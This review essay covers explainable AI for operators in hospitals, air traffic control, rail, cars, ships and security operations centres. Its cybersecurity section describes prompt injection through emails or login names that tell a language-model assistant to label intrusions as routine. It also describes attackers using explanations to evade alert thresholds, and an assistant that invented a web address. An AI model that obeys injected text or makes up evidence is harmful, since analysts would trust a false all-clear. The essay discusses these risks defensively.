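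Their second point is that a post hoc explanation is itself an approximation, which can be wrong about the model. A doctor who uses one to check a doubtful prediction therefore has to question the explanation too. Ghassemi and colleagues would have hospitals rely instead on thorough validation in the kinds of patients the software will be used for. They compare this with prescribing drugs on the basis of trials, without fully understanding how the drugs work. They still think explanations can help developers find faults. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) describes one such use, which is detecting possible bias when a patient's race has disproportionate importance across many predictions.

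Advocates of bedside explanations reply that validation can show a model is right about 90% of patients without identifying the 10% it gets wrong. A doctor who suspects that a patient is in that 10% needs something specific to dispute, and so does a patient who wants a second opinion. Without an explanation, doctors may ignore the advice. In a German study reviewed by Van Dort and colleagues, physicians relied on their own assessment when they could not understand the rationale for a recommendation. This protects patients from bad advice but also wastes good advice.

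The two sides disagree partly about whether an explanation can be both true and usable. *Explainable AI in medicine* (2025) requires an explanation to give accurate and relevant information about how the output came about, and to be understandable to the clinician. The paper acknowledges that these requirements are in tension, because a full account of a complex model would take more time to read than a clinician has. Ghassemi and colleagues' objection is strongest against explanations that are made understandable by giving up accuracy or relevance.

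Evidence since 2021 mostly supports the doubts about heatmaps. Jabbour and colleagues found that they gave clinicians no significant protection against a biased model, and heatmaps did not make 92 radiologists reading mammograms rely less on incorrect suggestions. An eye-tracking study cited by Ud Din and colleagues found that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe. This is a serious problem for the argument that explanations help doctors contest bad advice, since a doctor who doesn't look harder at such advice is unlikely to contest it.

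But these experiments don't show that validation would work better, because none of them compared an explanation with a validation report. Clinicians might ignore the report too, or read one from a hospital with different patients. Ud Din and colleagues found almost no research on what happens to patients afterwards, and none that followed clinicians over time. Still, a hospital should not accept a poorly validated model just because it provides explanations.

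Validation finished last year can't reveal that today's blood result is missing, but an explanation can if it shows the model's inputs. In one hospital network, the malnutrition tool calculated its score at set times of day, when key data for some patients were not yet available. A display that listed the inputs and their age would let a dietitian spot that at once, as it would let an officer spot an old AIS report. The clinicians who assessed infants for cerebral palsy could contest a prediction because the graph pointed them to specific seconds of video, which they could judge for themselves. In both cases, the explanation directs the clinician to evidence about the patient, so the clinician doesn't have to believe the model's account of itself.

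### The image reader and the intensive-care team

Clinicians need different explanations, even within a single specialty. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026), a doctor looking through an endoscope may need to see where the abnormality is, while a pathologist may need evidence they can trace in the tissue. A patient needs a plain account of what the result means and how certain it is. The needs of a radiologist and an intensive care team differ even more.

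| | Image reader | Intensive-care team |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is there something suspicious here? | What is about to happen, and what should we change? |
| Evidence at hand | Mostly in the image, with earlier scans | Monitors, blood tests, drugs, the patient and colleagues |
| Useful explanation | The exact place, and what kind of feature the model responded to | The main factors, their trend and age, and a comparison of treatments |
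| Likely misreading | Assuming that the model saw what the reader sees | Treating a listed factor as a cause |

Clinicians can check a heatmap against the scan immediately, so one that marks the wrong place quickly loses credibility. Ten radiologists who tried several heatmap methods on prostate scans rated them poorly, mainly for inaccurate location. In another study of the same task, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on medical concepts. They rated these explanations better and also scored the scans better. The groups were very small and the study designs differed, but the results suggest that radiologists want to know what the model found as well as where.

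Radiologists may care more about validation than about either. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (2024), 25 of 47 Swedish breast radiologists said they would trust AI assessments to a high or fairly high degree, and 18 were uncertain. Some wanted proof that the system performed at least as well as a radiologist, and thorough tests on their own site's mammography equipment. One trusted AI on easy cases but less when the breast tissue was difficult to assess, an example of what Lee and See call specific trust. An explanation of one mammogram can't show how reliably the system performs on dense tissue.

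Intensive-care staff work with dozens of values that change by the hour, and the software usually predicts outcomes such as death or a dangerous infection. In one paediatric unit, participants said they had no time to interact extensively with the system. One said that working out what a figure meant at three in the morning would be "mental gymnastics". They wanted related findings grouped and a direct statement that oxygen was falling or a blood value was rising.

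In eight of the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, staff also asked for information they could act on, and some wanted to see which factors they could change. One pointed out that nobody can change a patient's history of high blood pressure. Explanations can also help staff act by comparing options. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with software that recommended treatment for sepsis, in which clinicians found comparisons of alternative treatments particularly persuasive. Contrastive explanations of a ship's manoeuvre also compare options, and both kinds of comparison can persuade someone to accept a bad one.

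Clinicians' wish to see factors they can change is risky because most of these models predict outcomes without establishing causes. Suppose software estimates the risk of death for a patient in shock, and the explanation lists a high dose of a drug that raises blood pressure as the largest contributor. The dose is a sign of how ill the patient is, and lowering it would reduce the displayed risk but might kill the patient. Van Dort and colleagues note that most of the models and explanations they reviewed were not designed for choosing what to change, and suggest that developers explain the intended use better. A warning in the manual is unlikely to be enough for a clinician on a night shift. The display could list such treatments separately as signs of severity, not as factors to change.

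There is little evidence yet on whether that would work. Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) designed explanations for software that helps set a patient's ventilator in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*. They started by observing that researchers know little about how clinicians use such displays in intensive care. A trial could include several patients whose largest risk factor is a treatment they need, and count how often the team proposes to reduce that treatment.

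## Aviation, rail and road: explanations under time pressure

A clinician can often wait for another blood test before acting on an alert. In transport, the time available to act ranges from months to seconds. The table gives rough times for three tasks.

| Task | Time before the action | What an explanation can cover beforehand | What has to happen at another time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a train timetable | Weeks or months | The alternatives, their costs and the assumptions behind them | Comparing the plan with how the trains ran |
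| Resolving a conflict between two aircraft | Minutes | Which aircraft, and how far apart they will pass with and without the turn | Learning how the system chooses, and reviewing hard cases after the shift |
| Taking over a car | Seconds | What the hazard is and where | Learning the system's limits before the first drive, and the reason for the request afterwards |

Operators can spend only part of the available time reading an explanation, because they also have to decide and act, and the vehicle needs time to respond.

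### Planning trains and running them

Suppose planning software proposes moving a freight train's departure in next year's draft timetable from 10:04 to 10:16. The planner can ask for the reasons, change a constraint, run the calculation again and see how the change affects the other trains. Seafarers who could edit a suggested route learned about the software in much the same way. The planner can also keep a full written explanation for the freight company that loses its 10:04 departure.

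While trains are running, a rail traffic controller has only minutes to decide. Suppose a late express and a local train are approaching the same junction. If the local train waits, it loses three minutes. If it goes first, the express loses five minutes and two trains behind it lose two minutes each, for a total of nine. A display could show both totals in one line, which the controller could read in a few seconds.

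That line leaves out the forty passengers on the local train who will miss the last bus, because this software counts train delays but not missed connections. A controller who learned this in training can allow for it. The display has no room to list everything the software leaves out, and the controller has no time to read such a list.

A train driver can't steer, so advice concerns speed. Software might recommend slowing down early to avoid stopping at a red signal. A short reason, such as "junction busy until 14:06", gives the driver something to check against the timetable. A longer explanation would draw the driver's eyes away from the signals. These examples are inferred from the nature of the work, and only trials with railway staff could show whether short reasons help them notice wrong advice.

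### What a minute costs an air traffic controller

Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same height at 450 knots. Their paths cross at right angles, and both will reach the crossing point at the same moment. Controllers who use radar commonly have to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart at this stage of a flight. A decision-support system advises turning one aircraft so that it passes behind the other. If the turn takes effect at once, the closest distance between them is

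CPA = *vT*(1 + sin *θ* − cos *θ*) / √(2 + 2 sin *θ*),

where *v* is the speed in miles per minute, *T* the minutes left before the collision and *θ* the angle of the turn. For a turn of 15 degrees, this comes to about 1.4 miles for every minute left. An aircraft that turns five minutes ahead will pass 6.9 miles from the other, and one that turns four minutes ahead will pass 5.5 miles from it. At three minutes the distance is 4.2 miles, so the controller needs a larger turn. Each minute spent reading therefore costs 1.4 miles of separation. The controller also has to give the instruction by radio, hear the pilot repeat it and keep watching the other aircraft.

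In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed air traffic controllers (ATCOs) from four countries when they would want reasons for an AI system's advice. The controllers imagined managing a busy sector while the system proposed turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. The researchers then went through 11 goals that an explanation might serve.

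All eight wanted explanations for writing a report afterwards, and seven wanted them for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted them for learning from the system, or for understanding why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. Only four wanted one when they disagreed with the advice. When the advice matched their own assessment, seven saw no need for an explanation and the eighth wanted one only on request.

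The controllers also ranked the goals by importance. Reports (median rank 9.25) and communicating with supervisors (9.5) came last, although they had the most demand for explanations. Checking that the advice was safe had a median rank of 1.5. With eight controllers, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant (p = 0.098). Still, the controllers mostly wanted explanations after the event, and two said that explanations for learning mattered more after live work than during it.

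Five of the eight saw no need for an explanation when they doubted the system. One said that distrust would make them sceptical of any explanation it gave. This casts some doubt on the proposal in *Adjust for Trust* that a system should offer supporting explanations when trust is low. The lack of interest in explanations of advice they agree with is more dangerous. If the controller and the system have overlooked the same third aircraft, the controller will accept the advice without opening the explanation that might have shown the mistake.

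For live work, the controllers suggested a "Why?" button that highlights the relevant aircraft on the radar screen, or a short message with the two aircraft and their headings. One said keywords were enough. Another wanted explanations at least two or three minutes before a conflict alert. They had only imagined the system, so they may have misjudged what they would use.

Their accounts of training are firmer evidence, because all eight had been through it, and all called explanations very important there. Instructors pause the simulator, point at the radar screen while talking, or go through a recording afterwards. One controller said that written instructions would take too long in fast-changing traffic. Control centres therefore already do much of their explaining outside the minutes before a decision, and could do the same when explaining software.

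### The German work on a digital controller

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) began designing an AI colleague for air traffic controllers by reviewing earlier research. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) groups controllers with medical staff and spacecraft operators, because all of them know their own work deeply but little about AI. They want the software's results explained in the terms of their profession and have little use for details of the model's internal workings.

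Medical staff want to know how a result applies to different kinds of patients and whether other experts consider it valid. Air traffic controllers need routes, clearances, the positions and speeds of other aircraft, and information for dealing with failures. According to a 1980 NASA report, spacecraft operators immediately reject a system that misreports the craft's state. The review covers 48 publications from many fields, and its remarks on these three professions are too brief to establish how their needs differ.

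Theis and colleagues advise giving controllers information at quiet times, when there is no conflict. The aircraft example supports this advice, but the source cited for it is a review of production logistics, not air traffic control. Theis and colleagues also report that causal information helps people in unfamiliar situations but can make people with experience in a field less confident and less accurate. This is another reason to test explanations on working controllers rather than students.

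DLR then consulted controllers in three workshops between 2022 and 2024 and an online survey in 2023 (Bruder, *LOKI*, 2024). The project produced a digital controller that can carry out some tasks itself. In simulations, it and a human controller together handled up to 25% more traffic than the maximum specified for the sector, according to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026). This figure comes from the developer and measures capacity, so it isn't evidence about explanations. According to the same announcement, trust depends on clear information about what the system can and cannot do, on training, and on introducing new functions gradually. An air navigation service can provide all of these before a controller's shift begins.

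A European project called CODA avoids part of the timing problem by limiting what the software may do. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that handles only tasks that are not critical to safety, while the controller alone keeps aircraft apart. The assistant has three modes: it only monitors and informs, it recommends an action and waits for confirmation, or it starts the action and notifies the controller, who can veto it.

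The third mode leaves the least time for an explanation, because the controller has to understand the action before the chance to veto it ends. CODA chooses the mode partly from estimates of the controller's state, so the controller needs to know which mode is active to make sense of the reasons for its actions. Veyrié and colleagues specify the design but don't measure whether it improves performance.

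### Reasons, or advice in the controller's own style

Several European experiments tested whether controllers respond better to advice with reasons or to advice that resembles what they would have done. In an early experiment, researchers showed 16 controllers their own past solutions, without telling them, as if they were the computer's advice. The controllers accepted this advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster than they did with advice in a different style.

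A later experiment varied both style and transparency. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed results from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an AI system that gave them one piece of advice in each of 18 short runs.

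The advice followed the controller's own style, followed the group's average style, or gave an optimised solution that ignored the controllers' habits. The display also had three versions. The simplest showed only the proposed heading, the second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the third also added text stating how far apart the aircraft would pass.

Controllers could accept the advice or change it. The table shows how much, on average, they changed the aircraft's advised closest distance in one of the two traffic scenarios.

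| Average change in nautical miles | Own style | Group style | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy (18 controllers) | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Sweden (14 controllers) | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

The Italian controllers altered the optimised advice least and the Swedish controllers altered it most, but the optimised software differed between the two sites. In Italy it aimed for about seven miles between aircraft and gave its advice early in the run, while in Sweden it aimed for over ten miles and gave its advice later. The "own style" advice was also unreliable, because the researchers had only six solutions per controller for each scenario and most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way every time.

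Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure, and if anything the fuller displays made responses less favourable. Westin and colleagues suggest that these displays made it easier for controllers to compare the proposed distance with their own preference. Consistent with this, in the second Italian scenario, controllers whose usual margin was close to the optimised one made a median change of zero when they saw the fullest display, while the others changed the distance by 2.57 miles. Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people make an informed decision about the advice, even if they reject it.

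Those rejections were not necessarily good decisions. All the advice was meant to solve the conflict, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations helped anyone catch an error. A controller who widens a safe seven-mile gap to ten may only be lengthening an aircraft's journey. The simulator also paused while controllers rated the advice, giving them more time to think than they would have had at work.

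A chart in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, from the same project, shows how easily preference can be confused with correctness. It labels a system that matches the controller's style but gives no reasons "Confusing AI", because it is "doing the right thing" for unknown reasons. It labels a system with an unfamiliar style and clear reasons "Peculiar AI". But a controller's usual solution can be wrong for the current traffic, and a system that copied it would repeat a mistake the controller is unlikely to question.

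In a third project, ARTIMATION, controllers saw advice alone, advice with good and bad options coloured green and red, or a fuller sequence with a timeline and a less efficient alternative. Fennedy and colleagues report that the controllers preferred the advice alone. The project also tried three feature-attribution methods on predictions of take-off delays. Controllers preferred one but criticised all three because the factors shown had little bearing on their work, a problem that better drawings would not have solved.

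### The passenger, the driver and the remote operator

Research on cars is harder to interpret because the people in the experiments had different roles. A passenger in a fully self-driving car has nothing to do, a driver may have to take the wheel when the system reaches its limits, and a remote operator helps the car from an office. Ranjan and colleagues reviewed 25 studies published between January 2015 and January 2023, and in 12 of them the car was, or appeared to be, fully self-driving.

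**The passenger.** Fourteen of the studies measured trust. Five found that explanations raised it significantly, and two found an increase that depended on the timing or on how risky the situation seemed. Six found increases that were not statistically significant, one found no effect, and none found a decrease. The median study had only 40 participants, which may explain some of the non-significant results.

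The evidence on anxiety is weaker than the review's text suggests. The text reports a significant decrease in four of five studies, but the table of results shows only one. The other three decreases were not significant, and anxiety rose slightly in the fifth study. In another study, explanations made participants feel more in control but not significantly safer. Comfort is a reasonable aim for a passenger who can't intervene, but it doesn't show whether the car is driving well.

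**Drivers taking over control.** At 120 kilometres per hour, a driver who reads four words a second travels 100 metres while reading a 12-word sentence. In the experiments where participants could accept or reject a car's proposed action, they typically had five to ten seconds to decide. The driver also has to watch the road during that time, so there is only time for a short phrase such as "lane closed ahead", preferably spoken.

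One study with 40 participants tested explanations given only after a request to take over. Participants understood the system better, but their trust did not change. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, was 14.7 for understanding, so the data were about 15 times likelier if the explanation had an effect. For trust it was about 0.3, so the data were roughly three times likelier if it had none. When there is no time to explain a request beforehand, an explanation afterwards can therefore still teach the driver something for the next one.

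Explaining the system's limits in advance helped more with the takeover itself. In an experiment with 30 participants, drivers given this explanation reacted faster and steered more safely when the car failed to act. This is the most useful result in the review for anyone who may have to step in, because the researchers measured what people did during a failure.

In another experiment, with 38 participants, explanations designed to improve situational awareness raised trust. Participants also watched the road less and did better on a second task. The researchers treated less watching as a sign of trust. That is harmless for a passenger, but it could be the start of overreliance for a driver who must be ready to take over.

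The reviewed studies mostly put participants in the position of someone in the car, so they provide little evidence about remote operators, who help from a distance. A self-driving car that has stopped behind a broken-down lorry can wait, which gives the remote operator more time than a driver has. But like a passive operator ashore, the remote operator starts without knowing what the scene looks like, so the display has to show the lorry, the blocked lane and the oncoming traffic before it explains that the only way round crosses a solid line.

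An explanation will not make a remote takeover safe if a moving car needs help within seconds. People supervising simulated ships did worse with 20 seconds than with 60, and a car's remote operator would have even less time. Designers would have to make the car stop safely by itself, and could then use the explanation to help the operator get it moving again.

### What carries over to ships

Ranjan and colleagues expect explanations of a system's limits to give seafarers a stronger sense of control. In the experiment with 30 drivers, such explanations also helped drivers handle failures more safely. The experiment used only one kind of failure in a car, so a shipping company should still run an equivalent test in a ship simulator. For instance, it could tell half the officers that the system misses small wooden boats, then compare how quickly the two groups spot one.

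Seafarers are expected to trust a system more if it explains an action and asks for approval before carrying it out. An officer on the crossing watch has several minutes to answer. But the preference for being asked came from older drivers, and in a study with only eight participants, having to decide increased mental effort. An operator ashore with three ships might receive three requests at once and approve them all without checking. The designer also has to decide what the ship does if nobody answers.

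In all five studies that compared timings, an explanation before or during the car's action produced at least as much trust as one given afterwards. The studies disagreed on whether also letting people decide helped. These results concern only trust. The air traffic controllers wanted explanations afterwards for reports and for learning, and ships' officers and accident investigators have the same uses for them. A ship's system should therefore show the explanation early and save it for later.

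The best content for an explanation probably differs between cars and ships. In an experiment with 340 participants, explanations that helped people understand the current situation produced more trust than those that only listed what the car had detected or those that predicted what would happen next. Mariners in Madsen and colleagues' simulator trials preferred predictions. The first study measured trust and the second measured preference, which may account for part of the difference. The tasks also differ. A ship's officer has to judge where several ships will be in fifteen minutes, while a person in a car mostly needs to know why it has just braked.

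Ranjan and colleagues point out that the experiments were limited. Simulated driving carries no real danger, and six studies recruited people from technical institutes, who already tended to trust the technology.

Ships also have crews, whereas most of the car experiments tested one person at a time. When the officer of the watch calls the master to the bridge during an encounter, the master has not seen the earlier advice and may have to take over within a minute or two. A display of the last few pieces of advice, with the time and reason for each, would show the master what the system proposed and which proposals the officer rejected.

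## Cybersecurity: explanations for analysts who sort alerts

Security analysts work in a security operations centre, a team that defends an organisation's network. The centre's software raises an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern, such as a run of failed logins, and an analyst decides whether an intruder caused it. Most alerts turn out to be about harmless activity, whereas a ship's officer or an air traffic controller usually gets advice about a ship or an aircraft that is really there. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that a centre receives an average of 3,832 alerts a day and that analysts ignore 62% of them.

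Most centres divide the work into three tiers. Tier-one analysts check each alert and either dismiss it or pass it on. Tier-two analysts investigate the alerts passed to them and look for connected events. Tier-three analysts search for intruders who have not triggered an alert, and refine the detection rules.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts at a large university sort an alert that names an outside internet address. The analyst looks up the address's reputation, searches the logs for the university machine that contacted it, works out which device was using that machine's network address at the time, and finds the device's owner. Analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs, and only a small fraction of the time judging the alerts.

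Attackers also change their methods when defenders learn to recognise them. One manager interviewed for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) said that even the best analysts' detection rules lasted no more than 30 to 90 days, and that machine-learning models lasted three to six months.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a detector checks 100,000 events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. It flags 99% of the malicious events and passes 99% of the harmless ones. All figures in this example are invented, and the table shows daily averages.

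| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |

The detector is 99% accurate, but only one event in 10,000 is malicious, so only about 10 of its roughly 1,010 daily alerts are real, or about 1%. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take 168 hours a day to check, or 21 eight-hour shifts. For half the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless event in 10,000, instead of one in 100. The same arithmetic applied to the sepsis alert in the medical example, but a much larger share of the patients on that ward, 5%, were ill.

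An analyst who dismissed every alert would be right 99% of the time but would miss every attack. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge explanations for these analysts. An explanation that only made them more sceptical of alerts would raise their accuracy while letting more intruders through.

An explanation helps most when it adds a fact that the detector didn't use. Suppose a detector raises 1,010 alerts a day, of which 10 are real. Suppose also that the outside address is on a list of known attack servers in 80% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones. About 18 alerts a day would then have a listed address, and 44% of those would be real. The other 992 would still include two real attacks, so the analyst couldn't safely ignore them. A list of the features that triggered the detector adds much less, because the detector has already used them. It helps only if the analyst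 can interpret them better than the detector did.

### What analysts ask for

Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners for about an hour each between November 2021 and September 2022. Only two were analysts by job title, and seven were managers. Participants were shown four kinds of explanation, which were highlighted features, a confidence figure, similar examples, and the history of the suspicious object. They thought highlighted features helped people understand a model and check that it was working. They also needed explanations that placed the event in context and pointed to an action, which existing methods mostly did not provide. One manager compared machine-learning alerts to a car's "check engine light", which signals a problem but leaves the driver to find out what it is.

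Participants cared most about whether a tool classified events correctly, and less about explanations. They said that customers stopped using tools with too many false alarms. Even simple detection rules could be hard to understand. A rule shows what it matched, but the same manager described staff hunting for whoever had written a rule to ask what it meant. Mink and colleagues also mention an earlier study of six US Navy analysts and two machine-learning tools, which found more basic faults, such as missing documentation and inconsistent screens.

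Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 people who worked in operations centres and interviewed 24 (nine in tier one, eleven in tier two and four in tier three). The interviewees wanted short summaries, signs of a known attack and clear next steps before any explanation of the model. One said that long explanations went unread during triage. Another wanted to know which logs or past incidents a figure such as 92% confidence was based on.

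One of the researchers' examples is a log entry for a failed login as "admin", a user that doesn't exist on that machine. Standard feature-attribution tools would highlight "failed password", "invalid user" and "admin", which the analyst can already read in the log. The table shows what would help more.

| Need | For the failed login |
|---|---|
| Raw evidence | The log entry itself, with its time and source |
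| Context | Whose machine it is, whether other machines had the same attempts, and what happened just before |
| Known technique | Password guessing, with a link to its entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods |
| Next step | Check whether any attempt succeeded and, if so, disconnect the machine |

Feature scores are even harder to use when the inputs are abstract. A network intrusion detector may use inputs such as the variation in time between data packets. A high score for that input may be faithful to the model's calculation, but the analyst can't tell from it which machine to look at. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists three main barriers to using explanations: a mismatch with the concepts analysts work with, poor integration with existing tools, and delays during live investigations.

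Analysts also need explanations after they have confirmed an attack. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) points out that to keep an intruder from returning, defenders have to know how the intruder got in and moved through the network. Analysts told Rastogi and colleagues that existing tools rarely connect alerts, so the researchers propose explanations that trace an attack across several alerts.

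Their own example shows how such a story can go wrong. It starts with three log entries: a failed password, a user gaining administrator rights, and an outgoing connection. The suggested explanation describes a break-in by repeated password guessing, although the log contains one failed attempt and no successful login. It also cites an ATT&CK technique for the Windows command line, although the commands in the log are for Unix. An intruder may well have caused all three events, but a tier-one analyst who accepted the story would stop looking for how the intruder got in, which the log doesn't show.

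Rastogi and colleagues report that participants would accept explained output even from less accurate systems if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One analyst reasoned that information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in 60% of cases, but this is true only if the analyst can quickly tell which cases those are. The researchers also drew a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. They based it on their scoring of what interviewees said about trust, so it is a reasonable hypothesis that still needs a trial with correct and incorrect alerts.

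### A language-model assistant at work

Analysts already use language models to interpret technical data and improve their writing. Banstola and colleagues summarise an analysis of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked such models over ten months, in which the analysts still made the decisions themselves. In another study, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model's help took less effort and were easier to read.

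Banstola and colleagues built an assistant inside the university's operations centre. Two doctoral students worked there as tier-one analysts during the 14-month study and designed the software around the routine they had learned. The assistant checks the same sources as a human analyst, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Six experienced analysts used it voluntarily on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026. The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

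In the first four weeks the analysts used the assistant on only three alerts. It gave its search results as text, which they would not accept even though it was correct. One analyst repeated every search by hand. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each source page. Of the next 105 reports, 95 included at least some of those screenshots, and in the last four weeks analysts used the assistant on 47.9% of the centre's alerts. Growing familiarity and a new report layout probably explain part of the increase, but the analysts' reasons for wanting screenshots are convincing, because the model can make things up in the text it writes, while a separate program captures the page.

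Analysts accepted the assistant's evidence more often than its judgement. They kept some or all of the draft text in 98 of the 108 cases (91%), the verdict in 72 (67%) and the recommended action in 74 (69%). In the other 34 cases they recommended no action, and they never added an action the assistant had not proposed.

The assistant marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single rule about a service that lets people connect to their own computer remotely. Such traffic looks odd in isolation, but the analysts knew that students at this university often set up the service. This is the base rate from the invented example, and it was not in any source the assistant could search. A centre could write down such facts for the assistant, but somebody would have to keep them current.

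In seven cases the assistant labelled the alert malicious and the analyst labelled it harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear error by the assistant. The alert's reference notes mentioned known malware as background, and the assistant's draft treated it as though someone had found it on the machine. A screenshot of a page about that malware would have been genuine but irrelevant, so analysts also have to check that evidence concerns the machine in question.

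In another case the assistant named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but it was the only invented item they recorded, so it is weak evidence that analysts checked routinely. By the final weeks one analyst said of the assistant, "I don't work tickets without the Companion".

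The study doesn't show whether the final verdicts were right, because nobody independently rechecked the alerts. If an intruder was behind one of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as harmless, the figures wouldn't reveal it. The analysts chose which alerts to use, and three analysts handled 100 of the 108. Analysts also deleted the assistant's statement of uncertainty from 26 reports. They may have had good reason, but a colleague who reopens one of those reports after a break-in won't know that the assistant was uncertain.

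The three main users estimated that the assistant saved them time, and Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30% to 50%. Two of the three had median times below their earlier estimates for working by hand. The third took a median of 20.6 minutes, compared with estimates of 8 minutes for a routine alert and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The recorded times include interruptions, so they overstate the time spent working.

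### When the opponent reads the explanation, or writes part of it

An intruder who reads a security explanation learns how to avoid the next alert, whereas little harm would follow if the cargo ship on the crossing watch could read the explanation on the officer's display. Suppose an analyst sees the message "This transfer would not have raised an alert if it had been under 40 megabytes." The analyst learns that the transfer only just crossed the limit. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening* recommends this type of explanation for operations centres because it suggests what to investigate, but the exact limit would also show an intruder that sending 39 megabytes at a time avoids the alert.

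Attackers could obtain such explanations by taking over an analyst's account, or by buying the same product and testing their own software on it. Banstola and colleagues did not publish their assistant's code or instructions because these would reveal what the centre detects and where its coverage ends. Secrecy only delays attackers, since they also learn by trial and error. Only four of Mink and colleagues' 18 participants considered resistance to such attacks important when choosing tools, perhaps because they deal with false alarms every day.

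An intruder can also shape an explanation without touching the software that produces it. Rastogi and colleagues found that analysts trusted explanations that referred to past behaviour, for example by noting that a user had never before opened a folder at that hour. An intruder with a stolen password can work during the owner's usual hours, or open the folder a little more often each week until the software counts it as normal. The explanation would then correctly show nothing unusual.

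Five of the seven disputes between the assistant and the analysts were about how much an address's clean reputation should count against a match with a known attack pattern. In four of those five, the traffic came from large cloud providers, where anyone, including attackers, can rent a server. The firewall had already blocked that traffic, so the analysts risked little by closing the alerts. If the traffic had got through, the clean reputation would have been weak evidence that it was harmless.

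Language models give intruders another opening because they read text that an intruder may have written. An email, a file name or a login name can contain instructions to the model, such as to describe the activity as routine maintenance. Banstola and colleagues limited their assistant to searches that can't change anything, and argue that a failed run therefore only wastes an investigation. That is true for the centre's systems, but a false all-clear could do much more harm if an analyst accepts it.

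Analysts can partly protect themselves against altered evidence by checking who controls each piece of it. An intruder who has taken over a computer can alter the records on it, but usually not the firewall's record of the same connection. An explanation should therefore give the source of each fact and show when two sources conflict, just as a ship's display should show when radar and AIS conflict.

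### Who should see what

Rastogi and colleagues propose matching the detail of an explanation to the reader's tier and access rights, so a tier-three analyst could open detection rule records that are closed to a tier-one analyst. The table also applies the idea to people outside the centre.

| Reader | Should see | Should not normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Tier-one analyst | Evidence, context, known technique and next step for the alert, and any gap in coverage that affects it | The full set of rules and thresholds |
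| Investigators, and staff who maintain the detector | All of that, plus thresholds, feature scores, and which version of the model raised the alert | Personal data unrelated to the case |
| Employee whose computer raised the alert | What has happened to the computer, what to do and whom to call | The rule that caught it |
| Other organisations | The method of attack and the signs to look for | Where the centre's coverage ends |

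If the detail is restricted, a tier-one analyst who can't see why a rule fired will have to look for the rule's author again, and one who doesn't know that the detector can't monitor certain machines may assume they are safe because they raise no alerts. Since these analysts already have access to sensitive logs, it seems better to show them the detail that bears on the current alert and record who opens the rest. It is harder to decide how much to show the employee, because the person using the computer might be the intruder.

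Context also reveals private information about people who have done nothing wrong. To explain that a login was unusual, the software has to show when and where the person normally works. Some of Mink and colleagues' participants asked for explanations that protect privacy, and the university's assistant ran its models on the centre's own hardware so that names and device records did not leave it.

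### Ships as targets

*Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* cites a survey by DNV, a company that certifies ships, in which 31% of maritime professionals reported a cyber-attack between October 2023 and October 2024. Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones interviewed 76 people from 16 countries for the paper about remotely operated and autonomous ships. The interviewees included 21 former mariners with professional certificates, 12 deck cadets, and 18 people who had worked in maritime cyber security.

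Interviewees most often mentioned false or jammed satellite positioning signals. They mentioned ransomware, which locks a computer until the owner pays, and falsified AIS messages less often. All but one thought a cyber incident would be at least as serious on an uncrewed ship as on a crewed one. There might be nobody on board to notice a problem or take manual control. Some interviewees also warned that an attack on a remote operations centre could affect a company's whole fleet.

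The interviewees said that the industry struggles to tell an attack from an ordinary failure, and they wanted training in this. The difference affects what an operator can still trust. If a satellite receiver breaks down, the other instruments are probably sound, but an intruder on the ship's network might have altered several instruments so that their readings agree, and might also have altered the display that explains the system's decisions. Interviewees asked for alerts that flag a possible cyber incident, and for the navigation system to show how it reaches its decisions so that operators can check its data.

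Interviewees doubted that one person could be both a remote operator and a security analyst, and suggested placing a security specialist in or beside the navigation team. Operators would still need to know enough security vocabulary to talk to the specialist. Interviewees also warned that a security operations centre might conclude, without the master knowing, that a ship was no longer fit to sail.

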